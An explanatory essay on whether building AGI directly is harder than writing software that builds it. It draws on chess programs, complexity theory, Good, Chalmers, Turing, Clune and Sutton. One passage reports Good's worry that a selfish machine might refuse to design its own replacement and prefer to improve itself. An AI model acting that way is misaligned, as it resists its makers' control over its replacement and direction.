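# Is it harder to build AGI, or to build software that builds AGI?

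## The two tasks, and what "harder" can mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with the general abilities of a person, as opposed to a program that can only do one task, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Engineers could design the machine themselves, or they could write software that designs it for them. Forecasters care which task is harder because it bears on which milestone to expect first and how long the gap between them will be. The answer depends heavily on what counts as software that builds AGI, and on what "harder" means.

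### What counts as AGI

The working definition of AGI is an AI system that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do. People disagree about which tasks count and whose performance the system must match.

On tasks, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked for a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that the word "cognitive" shuts out physical tasks such as locomotion, so that a system of this kind would not really be general. On the bar, *A Definition of AGI* (2025) asks for the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores AI systems from 0% to 100% on the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. Other definitions ask for machines that beat human workers at every task, and more cheaply. Aguilera Briones (2026), in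 *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" conceals at least three choices: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. Aguilera Briones then ran the claim that current systems already are AGI through several families of definition. Only the performance-based family certified it. (One person did all the scoring, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so this is an illustration more than a measurement.)

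How the two tasks compare depends heavily on how high the bar for AGI is set. A well-educated adult picked at random cannot do frontier AI research, so a machine at that level would qualify as AGI under the 2025 definition but might still be unable to build another AGI. A machine that matched the best specialists in every intellectual field would also match the best AI researchers. The working definition fits this second standard, since AI research is intellectual work that people do. Adding physical labor to the requirements would instead widen the gap between what an AGI must do and what an AI researcher must do, because AI research is mostly desk work.

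### How engineers make a present-day model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers write the code that lays out the network and the training code that adjusts the weights, which start out random. For a language model, the training code feeds the network text from an enormous collection, compares its prediction of the next word (or fragment of a word) with the actual one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, a method called gradient descent. This continues for trillions of words, over weeks or months, on thousands of specialized chips. Developers then usually train the model further on tasks with feedback, often a verifiable reward, meaning a success signal that a computer can check by itself, such as a passed test. People write the training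 code, gather the data and pay for the computing power, but they don't choose the weights, which hold nearly everything the model can do.

### The builder and its two kinds

A builder is software that, once started and given computing power and data, produces an AGI with little or no further human design work. It could take two quite different forms.

A learning or search procedure is a fixed program that finds a capable system by training, or by trial and selection, without understanding what it makes. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) proposed one called an "AI-generating algorithm", which would learn its own network designs, learning rules and training environments. He contrasted this with what he called the manual path, in which researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence separately and somebody eventually has to combine dozens or hundreds of them. His example of a procedure that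 has already worked is Darwinian evolution, a very simple process that produced the human mind.

An automated AI researcher is an AI system that does the work of human AI scientists and engineers. It would read earlier results, pick an experiment, write the code, run it, work out why it failed and try something else. It has to be good at this difficult job, but it might need far fewer attempts than a search procedure, which can be very simple if it has enough computing time.

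If a training run started tomorrow produced an AGI, today's training code would meet the definition of a builder, and its engineers would have completed both tasks at once. Normally, though, people redesign the network, the data and the training recipe between runs, and a builder would have to take over this work. Clune therefore placed most of machine learning on the manual path, even though nearly every system in the field learns its weights.

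For the same reason, a builder differs only in degree from a tool that helps people. Programs already choose settings that researchers used to pick by hand. If researchers also let them choose the layout of the network, and then the next experiment, people do less of the design, but no single step turns the tool into a builder. Even Clune allowed that people might have to supply some parts of his algorithm, such as the types of artificial neuron. "Builder" refers to the far end of this scale, where people do almost none of the design.

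### Four measures of difficulty

*Human design effort* is the time people spend thinking, programming and debugging. For software that builds AGI, that effort ends once people can start the software and leave it to run on its own.

*Total resources* also include the computing power, experiments, data and time that a builder uses after people have written it. The two measures can differ by almost any amount. Evolution needed no designer, but it needed, in Clune's words, "unfathomable amounts of computation".

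*Length of the shortest description* is a measure from mathematics, where it goes by the name of Kolmogorov complexity. Write $K(x)$ for the number of bits in the shortest program that outputs $x$. Time plays no part in it, so a program that needs a trillion years to produce its output counts the same as one that needs a second. Now take a builder $B$ that turns data $D$ (including any random numbers it uses) into an AGI $A$. The builder and its data together already amount to a program that outputs $A$, so

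$$K(A) \le K(B) + K(D) + \text{a small constant}.$$

However large and complicated the AGI looks, its shortest description cannot be much longer than that of the builder plus the data. No general method can compute $K$, so in practice one can only compare the descriptions that people have found.

Forecasters mostly care about *date of arrival*, which depends on difficulty but also on where the money and the researchers go. An easier task can be completed later than a harder one if few people work on it. Clune thought, with high uncertainty, that the AI-generating path was somewhat more likely to reach general AI first, but complained that almost everybody was working on the other one.

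### Chess by hand and chess by software

Engineers have followed both routes to the end in chess, with a champion-level player in the place of AGI.

On 11 May 1997 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, lost a six-game match to the IBM supercomputer Deep Blue by 3.5 points to 2.5. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999), written by the designer of the machine's chips, describes how it worked. Deep Blue searched through possible moves and replies and scored the resulting positions with an evaluation function, a formula devised by people to measure how good a position is. Its many terms included pins, trapped pieces, pawn structure and rooks on the seventh rank. For an uncastled king, it calculated three separate safety values and blended them according to how easily the king could castle. In a first match in 1996, Kasparov had found gaps in the machine's chess knowledge and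 won the last two games. The team responded by putting chess knowledge ahead of speed in the new chip. They also made the weight of each positional feature adjustable from software, and changed weights between games during the 1997 match. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin helped improve the evaluation.

AlphaZero, a program from the laboratory DeepMind, had no such formula. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, list the knowledge they gave it: the rules, the grid shape of the board, the typical number of legal moves (which set how much randomness to add during training), and a cap on the length of a game. The rest came from a loop. A neural network with weights $\theta$, random at first, takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and a forecast of the result, $v$. The program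 plays against itself. Before each move it runs 800 simulated continuations guided by the network, and these yield a better set of move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. When the game ends, the rules supply the true result $z$: $-1$ for a loss, $0$ for a draw, $+1$ for a win. Gradient descent then changes the weights so as to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

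The first term is the error in the forecast, the second brings the network's move choices closer to those of the search, and the third, scaled by a constant $c$, keeps the weights small. A better network improves the search, which gives the network better targets. In chess, this training ran for 44 million games.

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, gave a fuller account in *Science* a year later. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program with a handcrafted evaluation, after four hours of training. The fully trained AlphaZero then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest.

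| | Deep Blue, from Hsu | AlphaZero in chess, from Silver and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Predecessor machines from 1986; match won in 1997 | Preprint in 2017; full paper in 2018 |
| Source of the evaluation | People, in custom hardware and adjustable weights | About 9 hours of self-play training |
| Hardware for training | No comparable training run | 5,000 first-generation and 16 second-generation TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) |
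| Hardware for playing | 30 processors and 480 chess chips | One machine with 4 TPUs and 44 processor cores |
| Positions searched per second | 200 million | 60,000 |

AlphaZero did better than Deep Blue on human design effort, although its team was no smaller. Deep Blue had a core team of three, according to the Computer History Museum's *The core Deep Blue team*, and a group photograph in the same collection, *IBM Deep Blue Team*, shows six people. The AlphaZero paper has thirteen authors, four of whom designed the algorithm with advice from most of the others. They also built on two earlier DeepMind Go programs, AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero's saving was in the work specific to chess. Hsu's line of machines took eleven years to get from the first prototype to the win over Kasparov, and the result played only chess. DeepMind's team used the same network design, the same search and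 almost the same settings for shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and trained a separate copy for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a program can be both general and strong. The saving grows with the number of tasks, so it ought to matter a lot for AGI, which has to handle very many.

AlphaZero's lead is much less secure once the computing power used to train it is counted. The chess games alone took nine hours on 5,000 chips, or 45,000 chip-hours, and Go took 13 days, or about 1.5 million chip-hours. (The preprint lists 64 second-generation chips instead of 16, which hardly changes the totals.) Daylen Yang, an engineer who contributes to Stockfish, told Scientific American that AlphaZero could acquire chess knowledge automatically, "at least if you have Google's 5,000 TPUs". Deep Blue needed no training of this kind, but its makers did have a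 supercomputer and a custom chip that took three years to design. Neither team put a price on its work, so we don't know which project cost more, but producing Deep Blue almost certainly took less computing power.

AlphaZero also seems simpler than Deep Blue by length of description, judging from the written record. Its whole algorithm fits in pseudocode in a supplement, while Deep Blue's evaluation function alone took up about 66,000 logic gates on each chip. The trained AlphaZero network is a very long list of numbers, but the training code and the rules are enough to produce another player of about the same strength. Silver and colleagues found similar performance in every independent run. On this measure, the player is hardly more complex than its builder, and the 44 million training games add nothing to the length of the description.

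In chess, the hand-built machine arrived twenty years before the one that learned, even though researchers had already tried learning. NeuroChess, a 1995 program that learned to evaluate positions, won 13% of its games against the ordinary program GnuChess, as Silver and colleagues recount. In Go, the learning route succeeded first. In 1999 Hsu thought the game might be well beyond computers for the near future. Researchers never found hand-written rules that played it well, according to *Learning to Play*, and the programs that mastered it had learned how. So even a single measure, such as date of arrival, can rank the two routes differently from one game to the next.

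Chess and Go are also unusually convenient for a builder, because their rules are complete and every game ends with an indisputable score. Nobody has a scoring rule for all intellectual work, and much of the disagreement about AGI is about how far a builder could get without one.

### Four views

One view is that the two tasks are equally hard, because an AGI could build an AGI and a working builder would produce one, so solving either problem solves both. A second tradition, from Alan Turing's proposal of a "child machine" to Clune, holds that the builder is easier because learning and search can replace design that people would find too difficult. Others think the builder is easier because AI research is one occupation among thousands, and a machine could do it well without being able to do the rest. Others disagree, arguing that AI research draws on so much of human thought that only a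 general intelligence could do it, so people would have to create AGI before they could create the builder.

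## The view that the two tasks are equally hard

The argument that the two tasks are equally hard consists of two reductions. A reduction is an argument that anyone who can solve one problem can solve another with a stated amount of extra work. Mathematicians often use a pair of reductions, one in each direction, to show that two problems are about equally hard without knowing how hard either one is. This method is useful here because nobody knows how hard it would be to build an AGI or software that builds one.

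Let $C(A)$ be the minimum total resources needed to get an AGI, and $C(B)$ the minimum needed to get a builder.

- Anyone who has a builder can start it and wait. If the run costs $R$, then $C(A) \le C(B) + R$.
- Anyone who has an AGI can give it the job its makers had. If setting it to work costs $S$, then $C(B) \le C(A) + S$.

Put together,

$$-R \;\le\; C(B) - C(A) \;\le\; S, \qquad\text{so}\qquad |C(A) - C(B)| \le \max(R, S).$$

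If $R$ and $S$ are both small, the two tasks are about equally hard. Building a builder can be at most $S$ harder than building an AGI, but building an AGI can be as much as $R$ harder than building a builder, and $R$ could be enormous.

Three cases with invented numbers, in billions of dollars, show how this works:

| | Builder cheap to run | Builder very expensive to run | Builder hard to write |
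|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a builder directly | 20 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Designing an AGI by hand | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Running the builder ($R$) | 5 | 10,000 | 5 |
| Setting an AGI to work ($S$) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Cheapest AGI** | 25 | 300 | 300 |
| **Cheapest builder** | 20 | 20 | 310 |

If the builder costs 20 to write and 5 to run, people can use it to get an AGI for 25. If running it costs 10,000, they are better off designing the AGI by hand for 300, which is fifteen times the cost of writing a builder that nobody can afford to run. (If hand design were impossible, the AGI would cost 10,020, about 500 times as much as the builder.) If the builder is very hard to write, people design the AGI by hand and use it as the builder, for a total of 310.

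### Getting an AGI by running a builder

Running a builder is one way of building an AGI. This is true by definition as long as "building AGI" covers every possible route.

People often use "building AGI" more narrowly, to mean that engineers design the machine themselves, and in that sense the claim that the two tasks are equally hard fails. AlphaZero's training code produces a chess player in nine hours, but it doesn't help anyone write Deep Blue's evaluation function by hand. Software that builds AGI could likewise produce one without bringing its owners any closer to designing one themselves. Designing an AGI by hand might then be harder than writing that software, and the argument for equal difficulty doesn't limit how much harder.

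A program's owners can't be sure that it can build an AGI until it has done so. If a run takes a year, they lose a year on every failed candidate, so an accurate estimate of $R$ has to include the failed runs.

### Getting a builder by putting an AGI to work

The idea that an AGI could do its makers' job goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the machines that came after them.

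Good (1951), in *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, guessed that a machine would probably overtake people at about the point where it could do its own programming, so the two milestones would nearly coincide. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described the steps. People would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend many times as much to reach that of a human baby, and a small percentage more to reach "the baby Newton and better". They would educate it, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. He guessed that all this would happen by 1978. Teaching the machine how it works and telling it what to do are roughly what $S$ requires, and neither looks expensive compared with creating the machine.

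The argument that the two tasks are equally hard relies on a weaker claim than Good's. The AGI only has to match its makers, not surpass them, and an AGI under the working definition does, since its abilities include AI research.

An AGI stored on a disk, together with a command that copies it, is literally software that produces an AGI, but this trivial case has to be excluded. If it counted, $S$ would be close to zero even though nobody had automated any research. If the AGI came out of a training run, its makers also have the training code, which is a less trivial builder but still one of the simple kind. They have an automated AI researcher only if the AGI can do the design work that led to the training code.

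Building AGI may be too much for one machine. The first AGI could well be the work of thousands of people with warehouses full of chips, and a system with the abilities of one person can't replace them any more than one good engineer could.

The usual reply is that an AGI is a file, and its owners can run as many copies as their hardware allows. Training a system tends to need far more hardware than running it. AlphaZero trained on about 5,000 chips and played on four, so the training hardware could have run more than a thousand copies at once. If the ratio is similar for an AGI, its makers will be able to run a large research staff of copies as soon as training ends. Good expected such machines to communicate so closely that it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several".

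This reply seems right about the number of workers, but it is too optimistic about the speed of the work. Copies of one system probably share its blind spots, so a thousand of them may accomplish much less than a thousand different researchers. They also have to wait for experiments. *Why AI may not foom*, an online essay skeptical of sudden takeoffs, gives the example of a programmer who spends 5% of the working day looking through code. A perfect tool for that task would speed the programmer up by only about 5%. Likewise, if an AI project spent half its time waiting for training runs (another invented figure), an unlimited supply of artificial researchers would only double its pace. Running the copies also takes chips that could have been used for experiments.

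The essay also calculates how long an AGI would take to double the quality of its own software if it made progress exactly as fast as all the world's AI researchers combined. If they took 80 years to create it, each further year adds one year of research to the existing 80, and the AGI needs more than half a century. More hardware would shorten this, and the inputs are guesses. Building a second AGI should be a lot easier than doubling the quality of the first, because the AGI could work from its makers' code, notes and failed experiments. Still, there is no reason to expect an AGI that only equals its makers to be much faster than they were, unless its hardware has more computing power than their brains had.

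An AGI counts as a builder as soon as it and its copies can carry on the research without their owners, even if the research then takes decades. Those decades are time spent running the builder, so they belong in $R$.

An AGI might also be unwilling to build another AGI. Good worried that a selfish machine would not want to design its own replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. If getting an AGI to cooperate takes a lot of work, $S$ is larger than it seems.

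### If the first AGI is only average

*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) reconstructs Good's argument with explicit premises. It uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Like an average person, a machine that only just counted as AI couldn't do its makers' job, and a thousand copies of it probably couldn't either.

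To get from AI to AI+, Chalmers relied on what he called an extendible method, a way of making AI that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. If the first AI comes from such a method, its makers will soon be able to extend the method and get AI+. In the terms used above, the work of extending the method is part of $S$.

However, the method that produces the first AGI may not extend to more intelligent systems. Chalmers himself gave two examples. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at reproduction doesn't produce geniuses. Brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a brain on a computer, has the same limitation, because a more accurate emulation of an average brain would still have average intelligence. Chalmers answered that emulated brains, running on faster hardware or in large clusters, would help people find another method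 that does extend. He also thought that programming, machine learning and artificial evolution were likely to be extendible, since people can usually improve an algorithm and run it for longer.

The expectation that an AGI could be extended to match the best AI researchers is a reasonable judgment about how software normally develops, but it isn't proven. A system that learns mainly by imitating people might level off near their ability. AlphaZero far surpassed human chess players, but it could learn from the exact result of each game. Brain emulation could easily avoid the problem by starting with a scan of a good AI researcher's brain. The objection is strong only if the bar for AGI is low, since a machine that already matched the best AI researchers wouldn't need to be extended.

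Chalmers thought the most crucial assumption in Good's argument was what he called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail if returns diminish, so that a 10% gain in one generation produces, say, a 5% gain in the next and then 2.5%. It could also fail if more intelligent systems aren't better designers. An intelligence explosion requires the thesis, or something close to it, to hold over many generations. The two tasks could be equally hard without it, because that requires only one AGI that is as good at designing AI as its makers.

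He also noted that the process need not start at the human level. A system far less intelligent than people overall might still be able to design better systems, although he thought it was not obvious that such a system could exist. He restated the argument using a single ability, such as programming, instead of general intelligence. That ability might improve itself and raise other abilities with it. If he was right, people could have a builder well before they had an AGI. The reduction from builder to AGI shows that an AGI would be enough to make a builder, but not that one is necessary, so those who think that only an AGI could do AI research in practice need a separate argument.

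### The same argument in bits

A version of the tie also holds for length of description. The shortest description of an AGI can't be much longer than the shortest descriptions of its builder $B$ and the data $D$ combined, because a program can always produce the AGI from those two descriptions with a few extra lines that unpack them and run the builder on the data. *Semi-Countable Sets and their Application to Search Problems* (2019) gives the general rule for any program, its input and its output.

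The data has to include every random choice, such as the starting weights and the order of the training examples. A million genuine coin flips add about a million bits, because they can't be compressed. But engineers mostly use pseudo-random numbers, which a short program generates from a small seed, so these choices can add very few bits. The training text or other experience can't be compressed nearly as much.

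Conversely, the shortest builder is longer than the shortest description of the AGI by at most a constant, because a program that just prints the AGI is a trivial builder. So the two are about equally long, apart from the data.

Length of description is a poor guide to difficulty. A commenter on *Computation complexity of AGI design*, an online forum post, pointed out that random sequences have the greatest Kolmogorov complexity but are trivial to produce. The commenter added that someone who wants an AGI will take any program that works, however long.

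Time is missing as well. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that includes it, which *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) defines as

$$Kt(x) = \min_{p,\,t}\,\bigl\{\, |p| + \lceil \log_2 t \rceil \,\bigr\},$$

where the minimum is over all programs $p$ that output $x$ within $t$ steps, and $|p|$ is the length of the program in bits. Every doubling of the running time counts as one extra bit of program. If a builder runs for $T$ steps, then

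$$Kt(A) \le Kt(B, D) + \log_2 T + \text{small terms}.$$

This follows from a rule in *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) for chaining programs together. The running time now appears explicitly, as $\log_2 T$.

Suppose that one builder is 1,000 bits long and needs $2^{500}$ steps, while another is 1,400 bits long and needs $2^{80}$. These numbers are invented, and both lengths include the builder's data. The first builder is better by length alone, but $2^{500}$ is about $10^{150}$ steps, which no computer will ever complete. A large cluster of chips can manage $2^{80}$, or about $10^{24}$. The second builder is better by Levin's measure, with a score of 1,480 (1,400 + 80) against 1,500 (1,000 + 500). Its extra 400 bits are design work that cuts the running time by a factor of $2^{420}$.

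The logarithm comes from universal search, a procedure Levin published in 1973 that runs every possible program at once. *Universal Search* (2003) explains that one program gets half of the computer's time, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on, until one produces a correct answer. In a common version, a program of $\ell$ bits gets a share of $2^{-\ell}$. If it would have found the answer in $t$ steps on its own, the search finds the answer in about $2^{\ell} \times t$ steps. The logarithm of that number is $\ell + \log_2 t$, so Levin's measure is the logarithm of the number of steps a blind search would take. *The program is still there* (2026) puts this number at $2^{Kt}$, up to a constant factor.

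Universal search matters to the comparison because adding a reliable test for AGI to it would give a builder that fits on a page. Nobody has such a test, and even with one the builder would be too slow to be useful. If the best program for producing an AGI were just 1,000 bits long, about the length of one English sentence, the search would be slower than that program by a factor of $2^{1000}$, or about $10^{301}$. The non-technical guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* calls the method inapplicable in this form because of its huge hidden constants. Marcus Hutter later found a method that cuts the factor to five, but, as *Universal Search* notes, it adds a large amount to the running time instead.

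Levin's measure is still too lenient for practical purposes. A 1,000-bit builder that needed $2^{400}$ steps would score 1,400 and beat the usable one above, even though nobody could finish running it. The commenter on *Computation complexity of AGI design* made much the same complaint and proposed adding the running time itself instead of its logarithm.

The same commenter also found a loophole. A program meant to search for an AGI can skip the search and immediately output a second program that does the search when it is run. The post's author replied that a machine with such a long start-up wouldn't count as an AGI, because a sensible measure of intelligence takes resources into account. This seems correct, and it shows how the two tasks are related. A builder that does all its own work is an AGI with a long start-up time, $R$.

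The post conjectured that the code of any AGI has high Levin complexity. If so, any short program that builds an AGI would take too long to run, and evolution would have succeeded only by extraordinary luck. People would then have to reverse-engineer the brain, since they couldn't find an equivalent by search. A reader objected that the same reasoning would rule out programs for chess and object recognition, which already existed. The author answered that the argument applies only to general systems, not narrow ones like these, but admitted to "handwaving" and accepted that human-level AI might be feasible anyway. So the conjecture doesn't establish that $R$ is large, and the theory of universal search doesn't establish that it is small.

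### How much depends on the running cost

Universal search also shows that the cheapest builder is a poor comparison for AGI, because the cheapest builder to write will nearly always be one that nobody can run. A more useful comparison includes only builders that cost no more to run than some budget $M$ that people could pay. Then an AGI costs at most $M$ more than the cheapest of these builders. In the other direction, the bound is still $S$, provided the AGI can do its research within the same budget.

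With this restriction, the argument for a tie is strongest when difficulty is measured by human design effort. People who have written an affordable builder need to do almost no further design to get AGI, and people who have an AGI that can do its makers' work need only instruct and supervise it to get a builder. The argument also limits the time between the two achievements. If the builder comes first and its owners start it at once, AGI arrives when the run ends. A longer wait would have to come from failed runs, a shortage of chips or a decision not to go ahead. If AGI comes first and is good enough to do AI research, the builder should follow within the time it takes to set the AGI to work.

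The two tasks require about the same total resources only if $M$ is small compared with the resources spent on the research that leads up to the builder. If the run takes about as much as one large training run, the two tasks are close. If it takes an amount comparable to what evolution used, writing the builder could be a small part of the job, and a team could finish writing it decades before anyone had the computers to run it. Logic alone isn't enough to determine which case holds, or whether a builder that is practical to run is any easier to write than the AGI itself.

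## The view that the builder is easier because learning and search replace design

If people can leave most of an AGI's design to learning and search, writing a builder could take much less work than writing the AGI itself. The idea goes back to Turing, who reached it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) by estimating how long it would take to write the program by hand.

### Turing's estimate

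Turing wanted a program that could play the imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Estimates of the brain's storage ranged from $10^{10}$ to $10^{15}$ binary digits. Turing leaned toward the low end and thought that higher thinking used only a small fraction of the brain's storage. He said he would be surprised if the game required more than $10^9$ digits, which by his count was half the size of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, he calculated, about sixty people could write the whole program in fifty years if they never had to discard any work.

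The arithmetic agrees with his storage estimate, provided that the daily thousand are also binary digits and nobody takes a day off:

$$1{,}000 \times 60 \times 365 \times 50 \approx 1.1 \times 10^9.$$

With 250 working days a year, sixty people would need 67 years. Both figures cover only the time needed to write the digits. Discovering what the digits should be would probably take much longer.

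Turing therefore proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that a programmer would only have to write the mechanism. He expected the education to take about as much work as a human child's. A full-time private teacher for twenty years would add 20 person-years, compared with 3,000 for writing the adult mind.

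Turing didn't expect the first child machine to be good. An experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. He compared this with evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He thought it would go faster than evolution, because someone who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that would fix it. He had already taught one such machine a few things, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

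Turing also saw that rewards and punishments carry very little information, at most one bit each. A teacher who used nothing else, and gave one every second, day and night, would need more than thirty years to deliver $10^9$ bits. So Turing wanted the teacher to be able to give instructions in a language as well.

A child machine of this kind isn't quite a builder, because people still have to teach it and redesign it between attempts. The plan also depends on a newborn's brain having little built-in structure. Clune described animal brains as collections of many different modules that evolution wired together in a particular way. If a newborn's brain has that much structure, the child program could be long too.

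### Too many parts to fit together

Kristinn Thórisson, an Icelandic AI researcher, thought hand design would fail because of the connections between parts, however fast people could write the parts themselves. *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I* (Thórisson, 2009) draws on his experience of assembling large systems. One let Honda's ASIMO robot play board games with children, and another was an artificial radio host that learned not to interrupt its guests. Some of his systems had more than 80 modules. He and his colleagues had spent a decade on a method for building such systems and could extend it to millions of lines of code, but he judged the improvement over ordinary methods to be "at best linear", while unexpected interactions between modules grew exponentially.

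Thórisson called assembling a system by hand "constructionist," and his main examples of what goes wrong with it were attention and learning. They affect nearly everything a mind does, so an engineer can't build them as separate modules and connect them at the end. He proposed a "constructivist" alternative, in which people write a small seed that generates its own code and reorganizes itself as it learns.

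This is good evidence that one family of methods scales badly. Thórisson also proposed, as a hypothesis, that no extension of ordinary software engineering could ever produce a general mind. Conscious Entities' *Self assembly consciousness* (2010) noted that he listed features a constructivist system should have, such as a sense of time, but gave no detailed instructions for building one. His group did later build a system called AERA, which learned to conduct a TV-style interview by watching people do it.

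Clune had the same worry about the manual path in machine learning. His "very partial" list of the pieces that researchers might have to find and combine has nearly sixty entries, from convolution (applying the same pattern detector everywhere in an image) to planning and theory of mind. Each comes in several variants, and nobody knows how many pieces are missing from the list. Combining them may be even harder, since a variant that works well with some pieces can fail with others. Sixty pieces make 1,770 possible pairs and even more groups of three. The most ambitious projects Clune knew of had combined about six to thirteen pieces. He thought the full job might take an effort like the Apollo program, a big change for a field where small teams publish a few papers a year.

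### What Clune wanted to automate

Clune's alternative, the AI-generating algorithm, would automate three jobs that people now do: designing the network's architecture, designing how it learns, and choosing what it learns from. He called these the three pillars.

Laying out the network is the best-studied of them. A program proposes many layouts, trains a network with each, and keeps the ones that do well. When Clune wrote, layouts found this way had already produced the best results on two standard image-recognition tests.

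Automating the way a network learns requires one learning process inside another. A method called MAML, for example, searches for starting weights $\theta$ from which ordinary gradient descent can quickly learn any of a range of tasks. If $L_i$ is the error on task $i$ and $\alpha$ is the size of a learning step, the simplest version minimizes

$$\sum_i L_i\bigl(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta)\bigr).$$

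The expression in the large brackets is the set of weights after one step of practice on the task. The outer process therefore favors starting weights from which the network learns quickly, even if it does badly before practice. Other methods go further and train a network until it can learn through its internal activity alone, without further changes to its weights. Clune liked the resemblance to evolution, a slow and wasteful process that produced brains that learn fast.

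The remaining job is choosing what to learn from, which Clune considered the hardest of the three and the least studied. AlphaZero got a steadily stronger opponent by playing itself, but Clune pointed out that no amount of self-play in Go will teach a program to drive or write poetry. He wanted software that keeps inventing new environments, each a little beyond what the current learners can do. In an early experiment called POET, he and his colleagues did this with obstacle courses for a simulated walking robot.

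Clune gave several reasons for thinking an AI-generating algorithm would be easier to write. He guessed that it needs fewer pieces than a hand-built AGI. He also said a small team can start on a candidate right away, whereas the manual path eventually requires a huge team. Finally, he regarded it as the only approach we know can work, because evolution is a precedent.

### The record of learned systems

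Clune also cited history as a reason to expect that AI systems would eventually learn how to learn, instead of relying on learning methods designed by hand. Researchers usually begin by trying to program a whole system by hand, he wrote. When that proves too hard, they write the components and let a learning algorithm work out how to use them. Once they have enough data and computing power, they let it learn everything, and the result usually works better and is easier to apply to new problems. In computer vision, the intermediate stage relied on hand-designed detectors of edges and textures. From about 2012, neural networks that learned their own detectors from images outperformed them.

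Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), offered an explanation for this pattern in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that researchers work as if their computing power will stay fixed, although computing keeps getting much cheaper. Building human knowledge into a system helps at first, but the gains level off, and methods that can use far more computing power eventually do better. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defense research agency, entrants that used expert knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are too complex for people to write down, and that researchers should build in only general methods of discovery and let those deal with the complexity.

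Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, had plenty of both search and human chess knowledge. That makes it a weaker example than Sutton suggested when he counted it as a victory for massive search over knowledge. His other examples, and AlphaZero, fit his argument better.

The record better supports the claim that learned systems end up stronger than the claim that they arrive first. Sutton said that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, and Clune expected the manual path to produce better systems for some time. Hand-built AGI could come first, as Deep Blue did in chess, if manual methods level off only after they pass human level. Vision and speech also have the advantage of a clear measure of success, as board games do.

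Clune preferred his own path, but cautiously. The computing power it needed did not exist yet, which gave the manual path an advantage, and he said he would be much more confident in his path if vastly more computing power became available overnight. He also conceded that the manual path might need only a few pieces. But he thought that if a few basic principles could learn everything else, that would look more like an AI-generating algorithm than like manual engineering. This makes his position hard to refute, because some successes of hand design would count in his favor.

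### Writing the same thing by hand

People could in principle have written anything that a builder produces. A trained network, for example, is a list of numbers that someone could type in one by one. But they would need to know which numbers to type, and so far the only practical way to find out has been to run the training.

A better version of the objection is that people might write a different program, much shorter than the network, that does the same job. *Constructability*, an online post arguing that AGI written in plain code may soon be feasible, uses the chess program Stockfish as its example. Before 2020, when Stockfish contained no deep learning, its developers raised its rating by more than 700 Elo points while keeping the code about the same length. (Elo is a chess rating scale on which a player 700 points ahead should score about 98% against the other.) So a very strong system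 can be short enough for people to write.

However, Stockfish's developers had automated part of the search. People proposed changes to the code, and a program tested them. The post also proposes automating the writing of such systems, so a builder would produce its plain-code AGI. The example does show that a builder could produce something other than learned weights, and that Sutton may have been too quick to assume that whatever learning finds must be too complex to write down. It's weaker evidence that people could write an AGI unaided, since developers can measure every small improvement to a chess program by having it play more games.

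### Finding the right things to learn from

Designing a mind's education instead of the mind itself only helps if the education is easier to design. Clune admitted that he didn't know how to score an environment generator and called this a wide open question.

The obvious approach, rewarding environments that make the learners more intelligent, requires a measure of intelligence, which philosophers and scientists have failed to agree on for centuries. Even a perfect measure might be useless for most of the search. In an example Clune borrowed from the researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, someone who tried to breed intelligence from bacteria by giving them IQ tests would get no signal, because every bacterium would score zero. A score can also mislead. Clune remarked that rewarding engineers for devices that heated food a little faster would never have produced the microwave oven,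 because the technology came from radar.

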